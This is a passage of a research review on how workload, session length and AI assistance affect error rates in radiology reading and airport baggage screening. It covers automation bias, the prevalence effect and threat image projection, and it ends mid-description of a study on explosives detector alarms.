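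Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, sorted 254 errors into abnormalities that the radiologist overlooked and abnormalities that the radiologist saw but misjudged. Three-quarters were overlooked. Compared with the misjudged abnormalities, these occurred on shifts with a faster pace (6.0 cases an hour against 5.0) and later in the shift. The search model predicts this pattern if hurried readers stop looking too soon. But the overlooked abnormalities were also more often on CT scans and the misjudged ones on MRI scans, which contain more sequences to read, so part of the difference in pace may come from the type of scan. The study had no error-free cases for comparison, so it can't show that a faster pace raises the total number of errors.

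Long runs of work can lower detection even when the time per case doesn't fall. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists found confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first bowel scans they read each day and in 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one of the two hospitals, the average time per scan fell from 19.9 to 16.4 minutes over the day. At the other it did not fall, but detection declined similarly. Fatigue explains this better than haste does, unless the hospitals had put the most worrying patients first. Slower radiologists found slightly more polyps than faster ones, but the study had only seven radiologists.

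### Speeding up within a session

Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on readers who speed up by choice. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Readers' average time per woman fell by a quarter, from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the number of cancers detected, and conclude that accuracy improved because there were fewer false alarms. Differences between the patients can't explain the pattern, because for half of the women, two readers worked through the list in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went.

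Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings in Norway. Between the 10th and the 150th examination in a batch, the median reading time fell from 35 to 23 seconds. The share of cancers that readers caught fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, counting only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged.

The two results are closer than they sound, because the English data don't rule out a loss as large as the Norwegian one. The English estimate works out at about 8% lower odds of detecting a cancer by the 200th woman, with a plausible range from about 21% lower to 3% higher. In Norway, detected cancers fell by about 10% over a similar stretch, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings.

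Neither group of readers seems to have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In Norway, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly passed rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, while the share of cancers they caught fell. The signal detection measure of their ability to tell the two apart, d′, was 2.8 at both points. The readers had become more willing to pass a mammogram as normal, which misses some cancers but spares many more healthy women an unnecessary recall. Backmann and colleagues attribute only 17% of the decline in detected cancers to shorter reading times. Seeing one normal mammogram after another may account for more of it, by lowering readers' expectation of finding anything.

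Laboratory results also suggest that a modest speed-up does not itself cause readers to miss more findings. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, readers became 23% faster over 50 mammograms and 9% faster over 100 chest CT scans. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary of this research, the detection rate fell only in the CT session, where readers sped up less.

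### Practice and haste

A radiologist can read many scans in a year without reading each one quickly. Radiologists tend to become both faster and more accurate with experience, and those with higher annual volumes often perform better, though this doesn't prove that practice made them good, since the best readers may take on the most work. The English breast screening programme requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which takes about 96 hours at the programme's average of 69 seconds per woman. A reader could double that total by working another 96 hours, which adds practice without reducing the time per case, or by halving the time per case, which leaves much less scrutiny for each. Both produce the same annual volume, so volume alone is not a measure of time per case.

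Practice may also help radiologists more with judging a finding than with noticing it. In Patel and colleagues' sample, overlooked abnormalities made up a larger share of the errors by specialists with more than five years' experience than of those by newer colleagues. Experienced radiologists may well make fewer errors of both kinds, though.

### The dispute over caseload limits

Some professional bodies already recommend a maximum pace. The Royal College of Radiologists in Britain advised in 2012 that a radiologist should read no more than six CT or MRI scans an hour, including no more than two complex ones. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended a limit of four an hour in 2022. Over nine hours, those limits allow 54 and 36 scans. Ivanovic and colleagues want a much lower limit of 19 to 26 per shift. *Computed tomographic colonography* proposes at least 20 minutes for each bowel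 scan and a break after four scans.

Opponents reply that nobody knows where the limit should be. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two of them, Muroff and Berlin, think many studies of speed involve too few radiologists and scans to support general rules. Speed also affects readers differently, and one of the five in Sokolovskaya and colleagues' experiment had fewer major misses at double speed. Making people slow down does not reliably help either. It had no apparent effect on errors in a laboratory search for rare targets.

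In a 2020 American malpractice case over a missed bleed, the patient's lawyer used keystroke records to show that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck, or about half a second per image. Time per image is a poor standard because the scanner's software can divide the same scan into five times as many slices without adding anything to find. Time per scan is more defensible, but the right amount still depends on the patient.

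Limits on scans per shift can also leave scans unread, because a department that halves the number per shift needs twice as many shifts to read them all. *Computed tomographic colonography* supports minimum reading times but accepts that leaving a scan unread is worse than reading it badly. Ivanovic and colleagues' hospital began by evening out the most extreme shifts without adding new ones. That seems the easiest measure to justify on present evidence, since it doesn't require an exact threshold or move any patient to the back of a queue.

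Taylor-Phillips and colleagues oppose compulsory breaks in breast screening and would let readers choose the length of their sessions. Their evidence covers readers who set their own pace, so it offers little support for managers imposing a faster one. A fixed number of cases per hour also goes out of date when software, including AI that also reads the scan, changes how long a report takes. A minimum viewing time would remain effective for longer, provided that radiologists did not game it.

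## What changes when AI reads the scan too

AI that reads scans can reduce a radiology department's work by letting fewer people read each scan or by letting each person read it faster. The best evidence that it can do so without harm comes from breast screening, where it reduced the number of readings.

### Fewer readings per mammogram

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a Swedish programme could do without most of the second readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading had four steps:

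1. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms fell at each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.
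4. The radiologist then passed the mammogram, recalled the woman for tests or referred a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

Only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, so most women in the AI group had a single human reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

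| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly passed) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and interval cancers did not increase. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

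The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of it comes from cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Finding the additional cancers early may help many of these women, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some of the cancers may never have caused harm.

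MASAI removed second readings, so the average woman had about 1.2 readings instead of 2.1. Nothing in the procedure required radiologists to read faster, but the trial did not time readings, so it provides no evidence on whether each one received less scrutiny. The time saved is modest. English readers averaged 69 seconds per woman, and at that rate 48,444 fewer readings would save about 930 hours. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds and concludes that halving the number of readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

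The trial did try to change how radiologists judged each case. Hernström and colleagues wanted the visible score to introduce a "beneficial bias", making readers less ready to recall low-risk women and less ready to pass high-risk ones. In signal detection terms, the score shifts the reader's threshold to suit the prevalence of cancer in each risk group. Radiologists did not simply follow the score. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Their performance also did not visibly decline as they got used to the tool. The AI group's lead in cancers detected rose from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% over the whole trial, which Hernström and colleagues suggest could reflect learning.

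The result may not hold everywhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers.

### Faster reading of mammograms tagged normal

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, shows more about how radiologists divide their time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but either could choose to use a viewer with AI.

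The viewer tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist read one of these as normal, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 37.4 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without AI.

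The median reading took 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Radiologists evidently spent more time on mammograms where the software found something. It is less clear whether the normal tag made them faster, because mammograms with nothing suspicious are quicker to read anyway, and the study could not time readings done without AI.

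The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of those cases, or 48%. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. They do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

The software's "normal" tag may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers. Among mammograms that the software classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). But the gap is about as large as chance could produce, and it isn't adjusted for differences between the radiologists in each group. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't suggest that they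 were passing the mammograms with little scrutiny. Even if the whole gap were due to missed cancers, there would be about 16 of them, far fewer than the 204 found after a safety-net alert.

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. As a result, the AI group had a disproportionate share of easy cases. The researchers discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis to give the most weight to mammograms that, based on the tag and the pair of radiologists, were about equally likely to end up in either group.

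The adjustment changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the comparison group's (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) to slightly lower. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on a placebo comparison, where it correctly found almost no effect. It can't correct for unrecorded reasons for using AI, such as a radiologist preferring the AI viewer on quiet days. The software's maker, Vara, also took part in the study. MASAI's random assignment makes it the stronger evidence.

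### Rising acceptance in the search for lung clots

Radiologists may behave differently after years with a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists before and after an American hospital system introduced AI. When the software flagged a clot, radiologists rejected the finding in 30% of cases in the first year and 12% by the second. When it found no clot, they reported one anyway in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

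Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the fall from 30% to 12% reflects learning or automation bias. They had no independent verdict on each scan, but some patients were scanned again within 30 days. Among patients for whom the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI reported a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases. This suggests some of the early rejections were mistakes. But the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, and some of their clots may have formed after the first scan.

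Radiologists' rate of agreement with the AI was also a poor measure of how much attention they paid to it. Those who rarely hovered the mouse over its alerts (8% of the time) accepted about 81% of its positive findings, as did those who hovered often (45%).

The average radiologist's workload rose from 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Even the higher figure is only about one scan every three days, so the increase alone may not reduce the scrutiny each scan receives, though the study did not count radiologists' other work. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that the increase may come from changes in staffing or from the growing number of scans.

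They also report that diagnostic speed stayed stable at about 3.6 hours per scan and infer that radiologists did not spend less time on each decision. But the 3.6 hours run from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, so they measure turnaround, not viewing time. A radiologist who cut viewing time from ten minutes to five would shorten the total by about 2%. In the software's logs, the median time from opening a scan to finishing the report is 9.1 minutes. That is closer to viewing time, but there are no such logs from before the AI was introduced.

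Patient mortality was roughly unchanged, which rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a moderate one. About 10% of the scans showed a clot, and mortality among patients with a clot is above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. If radiologists had begun to miss an additional tenth of all clots, another 1% of all patients would have had an untreated clot, and deaths would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points. About 5% of patients died within 30 days, and with about 42,000 patients in each period, chance alone could shift that rate by 0.3 points.

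### When the AI is wrong

Hospital records seldom show whether the AI was right, so researchers have also deliberately given radiologists wrong advice. In an influential 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale with a suggested rating on screen. They told the radiologists that the suggestions came from AI, but had made them up, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and far less often when it was wrong.

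*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the same idea with nine readers, using brain scans. The table shows how often the readers rated scans as unremarkable when the AI falsely reported an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Experience | Mammograms: correct rating despite wrong advice | Brain scans: unremarkable, without AI | Brain scans: unremarkable, with false AI finding |
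|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the brain study, which had only 30 readings per cell. The mammogram experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the drop in accuracy reflects the loss of useful help. The brain study isolates the harm better because it compared the same readers with and without AI. Neither experiment put patients at risk, which may have made readers less careful than they would be at work.

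These results don't conflict with MASAI's. Suppose an inexperienced reader is right 80% of the time with good advice and 20% with bad. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reader is right in 77% overall, which is an improvement for a reader who would be right in 70% alone. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the reader is right in only 62%. A trial measures the average over all cases, while an experiment that gives readers wrong advice measures only the cases where the AI fails. Those failures matter most when they cluster, for example in one kind of patient.

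Bad AI advice can also change how a radiologist manages a patient without changing how they read the scan. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An audit that checked only the category would have missed these changes.

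AI can make radiologists more confident without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

A German study of four commercial tools found something similar with real AI output. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience each read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once alone and once with each tool. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three became faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. No tool consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists became less accurate with some tools because of additional false alarms. The researchers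 were concerned about automation bias, which produces false alarms when a tool is oversensitive.

### Reports that AI drafts

AI that drafts the report could save clerical time without reducing the time spent looking at the image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) by tracking the eyes of eight readers, including two medical students, as they reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways.

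| Type of report | Seconds per X-ray | Agreement with expert panel (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 | 0.58 |
| Blank template | 37 | 0.60 |
| Template that AI had filled in | 25 | 0.71 |

The template alone accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the saving came from readers looking at the X-ray for about 14 seconds less with the AI-filled template than with free text. Most of that drop also seems to come from the template itself, because the eye-tracking measures did not differ significantly between the blank and AI-filled templates. The accuracy gain was largest among novices, while more experienced readers' accuracy stayed about the same.

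The AI alone scored 0.81, so its drafts agreed more closely with the experts before the readers edited them. Khoobi and colleagues take this as a sign that readers engaged critically with the drafts. The readers did, but on balance their edits made the reports worse by the study's own standard. The hospital had trained the AI on its own X-rays, which may have helped it match the local experts.

The largest test in ordinary practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 earlier ones by the same radiologists. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. The radiologists still edited the drafts, and their edits amounted to about 31% of the draft's words for the typical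 chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

Other radiologists then judged 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. This is good evidence against a large loss of quality, although seeing the reports may have made it harder for the reviewers to notice omissions. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the others, but this is weak evidence because only about 0.14% of reports were corrected, and most errors are never caught this way. The time saving was 16%, too small to test what happens when throughput multiplies.

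In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a language model, to draft reports on 20 chest CT scans and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Reports based on the drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for reports based on a standard template. The study had only three readers and about 15 reports based on faulty drafts, so it could have detected only a dramatic failure to catch the planted errors. Several of the researchers also worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

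*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger gain in speed at a Singapore hospital. Eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then did so again at least four weeks later with AI that sorted the queue and proposed findings for the report. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

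That is nearly a fourfold increase in throughput, but the study did not measure accuracy. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, which Sridharan and colleagues describe as active oversight. The radiologists added a finding that the AI had not flagged in only 3.1%. The tool may have raised many false alarms and missed few findings. But it also prompted radiologists to agree or disagree with each finding it proposed, and nothing prompted them to look for findings it had left out. The radiologists had seen the same X-rays before, so familiarity may explain a little of the speed.

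AI does not always save time. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* describes a Dutch hospital where the median time from opening a chest CT to signing the report fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes after the hospital introduced software that finds lung nodules, but rose by 7.1% for emergency scans. The researchers left the effect on accuracy to future studies.

### Too little weight on the AI

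Radiologists can also err by ignoring good advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues summarise an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays and gave the AI's signals too little weight. Economists call this automation neglect. Probability theory shows what the right weight would be. If $L$ is how many times more often the AI flags abnormal scans than normal ones, a radiologist should update the odds of an abnormality as follows, with the weight $w$ equal to 1:

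$$\text{odds after the flag}=\text{odds before}\times L^{w}$$

Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 0.25, and the AI then flags the scan. The AI flags 90% of abnormal scans and 10% of normal ones, so $L$ is 9. Giving the flag full weight raises the chance to 69%. Half weight raises it only to 43%, so a radiologist who reports anything above 50% would wrongly dismiss the flag. Double weight, a form of automation bias, would raise it to 95%. The formula assumes that the AI and the radiologist make independent errors. Both work from the same image and probably tend to make mistakes on the same scans, so the ideal weight is somewhat below 1.

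A radiologist can underuse AI on average and still make errors by following it. For example, a radiologist who thinks a healthy patient has a 35% chance of an abnormality, and gives the AI's false flag half weight, will end up at 62% and report one. Experiments that test only wrong advice count this as deference, but they can't measure how often radiologists dismiss correct flags. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment measures both. Khoobi and colleagues' readers did worse than the AI whose drafts they were editing, which looks more like neglect of the AI's advice than deference to it.

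AI still changes radiologists' decisions, even though they give it too little weight on average. *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Meet Patel's secondary analysis of the data from these 227 radiologists, found that they were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up when they had AI. Telling everyone to trust the software less, in order to reduce automation bias, could therefore make overall accuracy worse. Showing radiologists how often the AI is right on the kind of case in front of them would be more useful.

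### Workflow features behind the better results

The better results mostly come from workflows in which radiologists form their own view before they see the AI's findings. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks only at the end of the reading, and PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a suspicious mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, read scans without seeing the AI's result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in that study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

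In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could see the wrong rating on screen while they formed their own. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made an estimate before they saw any advice, and they seldom abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results fit the expectation that wrong advice sways people less when they have already made their own estimate.

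Scrutiny also depends on what the AI does when it finds nothing. PRAIM's alert could only add a second look, so a radiologist who ignored it was no worse off than one without it. A normal tag or a draft with no abnormalities gives the radiologist a reason to stop looking, so any cancer the software misses has to be found in a shorter human search. MASAI carried some of this risk because low-scoring mammograms had only one reader, but that person still read each one. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, sorting cases by risk may itself change how readily radiologists flag a case as suspicious, because each list then contains more or less cancer than they are used to.

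Having a second person review AI-drafted reports can help catch errors, but it takes some of the time the drafts save. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), junior radiologists wrote better reports with AI drafts, scoring 4.36 on average against 4.12 without, and a senior radiologist reviewed every report before the hospital issued it.

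These comparisons don't prove which feature made the difference. The successful screening programmes also had accurate software, a narrow task and, in MASAI, experienced readers, whereas the worst results come from experiments that deliberately supplied wrong advice. A trial that randomly varied only the point at which the radiologist sees the AI's answer would give stronger evidence. A radiologist who reads the whole scan before seeing that answer saves little time on it, so a department that works this way has to save time elsewhere, as in MASAI, where fewer mammograms went to a second reader.

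## Searching for rare threats: airport baggage screening

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of each cabin bag for a few seconds, then passes the bag or sends it to a colleague, who opens it or swabs it for explosives. Forbidden liquids turn up often, but most screeners will never see a real bomb. Someone who checks the work of a very accurate AI is in a similar position, because errors are rare. Studies of baggage screening have measured how the rarity of threats affects the share that screeners catch.

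### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools.

| Pictures containing a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

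The miss rate more than quadrupled from the top row to the bottom row, but the number of missed targets fell by over 90% because there were far fewer targets to miss.

Training does not remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners caught a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

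Real threats appear far less than 1% of the time, and few laboratories can run enough trials to study such low rates. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rayed luggage for contraband. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players detected these items in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

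The players were not professional screeners, and they had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. But the game shows that the effect applies to each kind of target separately. Mitroff and Biggs make the same point about mammograms. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of them, while one sign of it, distorted breast structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. A reviewer of AI output could likewise become good at spotting its usual mistakes and still overlook an unusual one.

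### Why people miss rare targets

The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which in signal detection theory means their threshold for rejecting a bag has risen. Even when they look directly at a rare target, they are more likely to dismiss it as harmless.

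The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is misleading here because it assumes that the evidence varies equally among faulty and sound cases. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, estimates that the spread among harmless bags is only about 0.65 times the spread among bags with a threat. Suppose a screener with fixed ability catches 83% of threats and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless bags. If the screener's threshold for flagging a bag then rises by one standard deviation of the evidence from harmless bags, those figures drop to 63% and 2%. The standard formula gives a d′ of 2.0 before the change and 2.3 after it, so the screener appears more skilled despite missing about twice as many threats. If evidence from mammograms behaves the same way, the steady d′ of the Norwegian radiologists who sped up over a batch could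 hide a small loss of sensitivity.

A newer explanation is that people's minds drift when there is nothing to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search online for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Statistical models explained the missed targets at least as well without prevalence as with it, but fit much worse without mind wandering.

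The study's design may favour that result. It measured the effect of mind wandering by comparing searches by the same person, but measured the effect of prevalence by comparing a group of 27 people with another of 33, which is less sensitive. People also took longer to answer "nothing there" when their minds had wandered, so a long viewing time can be a sign of inattention.

Searchers learn how rare targets are mainly by experience. In a laboratory study by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), professional screeners knew in advance whether one in eight bags or one in two would contain a threat, but the false alarm rates in the two conditions still moved further apart between the first and second 20 minutes of work. The screeners' decision thresholds stabilised only after that. A reviewer whose AI has just improved may therefore keep checking as carefully as before for a while, then relax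 as they find fewer errors. A warning to stay alert is unlikely to do much if the reviewer's own experience contradicts it.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection measures catch rates and also counters the prevalence effect by making threats less rare. Airports typically insert fictional guns, knives and bombs into 1% to 4% of bag images, and screeners learn that a threat was fictional as soon as they reject the bag. Many countries require the practice.

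Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether inserting extra targets helps people find the real ones. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. For half of the students, they scattered 50 extra displays, each containing a T, among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each extra display whether they had found it. These students then caught more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. They also searched for longer before answering that there was no T (an average of 3.0 seconds across this and a similar method, up from 2.8).

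The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target inserted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, inserting mostly Ts helped mainly with Ts. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the inserted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A further experiment indicated that the insertions helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone would not produce the benefit.

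Based on the phone game's figures, screeners could detect a type of threat much more often if it appeared in more than 1% of bags rather than fewer than 0.15%. Projecting threat images into 3% of bags can achieve this for guns, knives and bombs, at about 1% each, but if the images were split among thirty types, each type would still be too rare. Projection may also do little to help screeners detect a bomb that resembles nothing in the image library.

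Most other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not examined. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but those also increased false alarms. Asking people to pick the item that looks most like a target eliminated the effect in one experiment. But this method flags an item in every bag, and the effect came back when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

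Screeners' results on projected images are also a poor measure of how well a whole checkpoint performs. Undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 95% of attempts in 2015 and in more than 70% in the next round two years later, IFSEC Global reports. These figures include failures in searching passengers and opening bags, so they are not miss rates for X-ray reading. Separating X-ray failures from the others would take better data. GAO (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, recommended that the country's screening agency collect complete results from its tests of X-ray operators.

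### Session length and breaks

European Union rules let a screener inspect cabin bags for only 20 minutes at a stretch before taking a 10-minute break or doing a different job at the checkpoint. Buser thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch a screen for a simple, rare signal. After 15 to 20 minutes, they typically catch fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly.

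Screeners who work for a long time catch fewer threats, but they also raise fewer false alarms and become faster, much as radiologists do over a batch of mammograms. One theory is that they save effort by passing bags more readily, without losing the ability to recognise a threat.

The 2020 laboratory study tested the limit directly by having 71 professional screeners inspect bags for an hour, some with a 10-minute break every 20 minutes and some with no break. Sensitivity did not fall over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect detection. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their work over months. At least one bag in eight contained a threat, so the study could not show whether people can concentrate for an hour when almost no bags contain one.

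Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an airport where screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint. One group could screen for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired, which they did after 35 minutes on average. Across 1,170 sessions and about 250,000 images, they rejected slightly fewer bags and decided slightly faster as a session went on. Their catch rate for projected threats fell with time only when they screened many images per minute. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern, with the catch rate falling 2 percentage points over half an hour when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds.

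In these results, missed threats are more closely linked to high throughput than to long hours, but the cause is uncertain. The researchers measured workload by how many images a screener got through, which depends partly on the screener's own pace. Someone who hurries will have a high count and will probably miss more, even if there is no queue. Tired screeners were also allowed to stop, so the longest sessions came from people who still felt able to continue.

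Time on task and workload together explained only 1.8% of the variation in detection of projected threats, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%. CASRA (2023), a summary from the Swiss research centre involved in the work, concludes that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes are feasible with little or no loss of detection, but cautions that the results come from one airport. An airport would probably catch more threats by finding and retraining its weakest screeners than by changing the length of a shift by ten minutes.

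### How screeners respond to automatic alarms

Explosives detection systems draw a frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material. According to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, current systems that combine several X-ray views detect 75% to 90% of bombs and give false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags. Systems based on computed tomography (CT), which build a three-dimensional image, could soon bring false alarms below 5%.

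Huegli and colleagues tested how screeners respond when such a machine is wrong. They analysed the decisions of 99 professional screeners, each of whom inspected 534 bags with a simulated detector. The detector flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms. One group's false alarms were all on harmless bags, another's were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group saw some of each.

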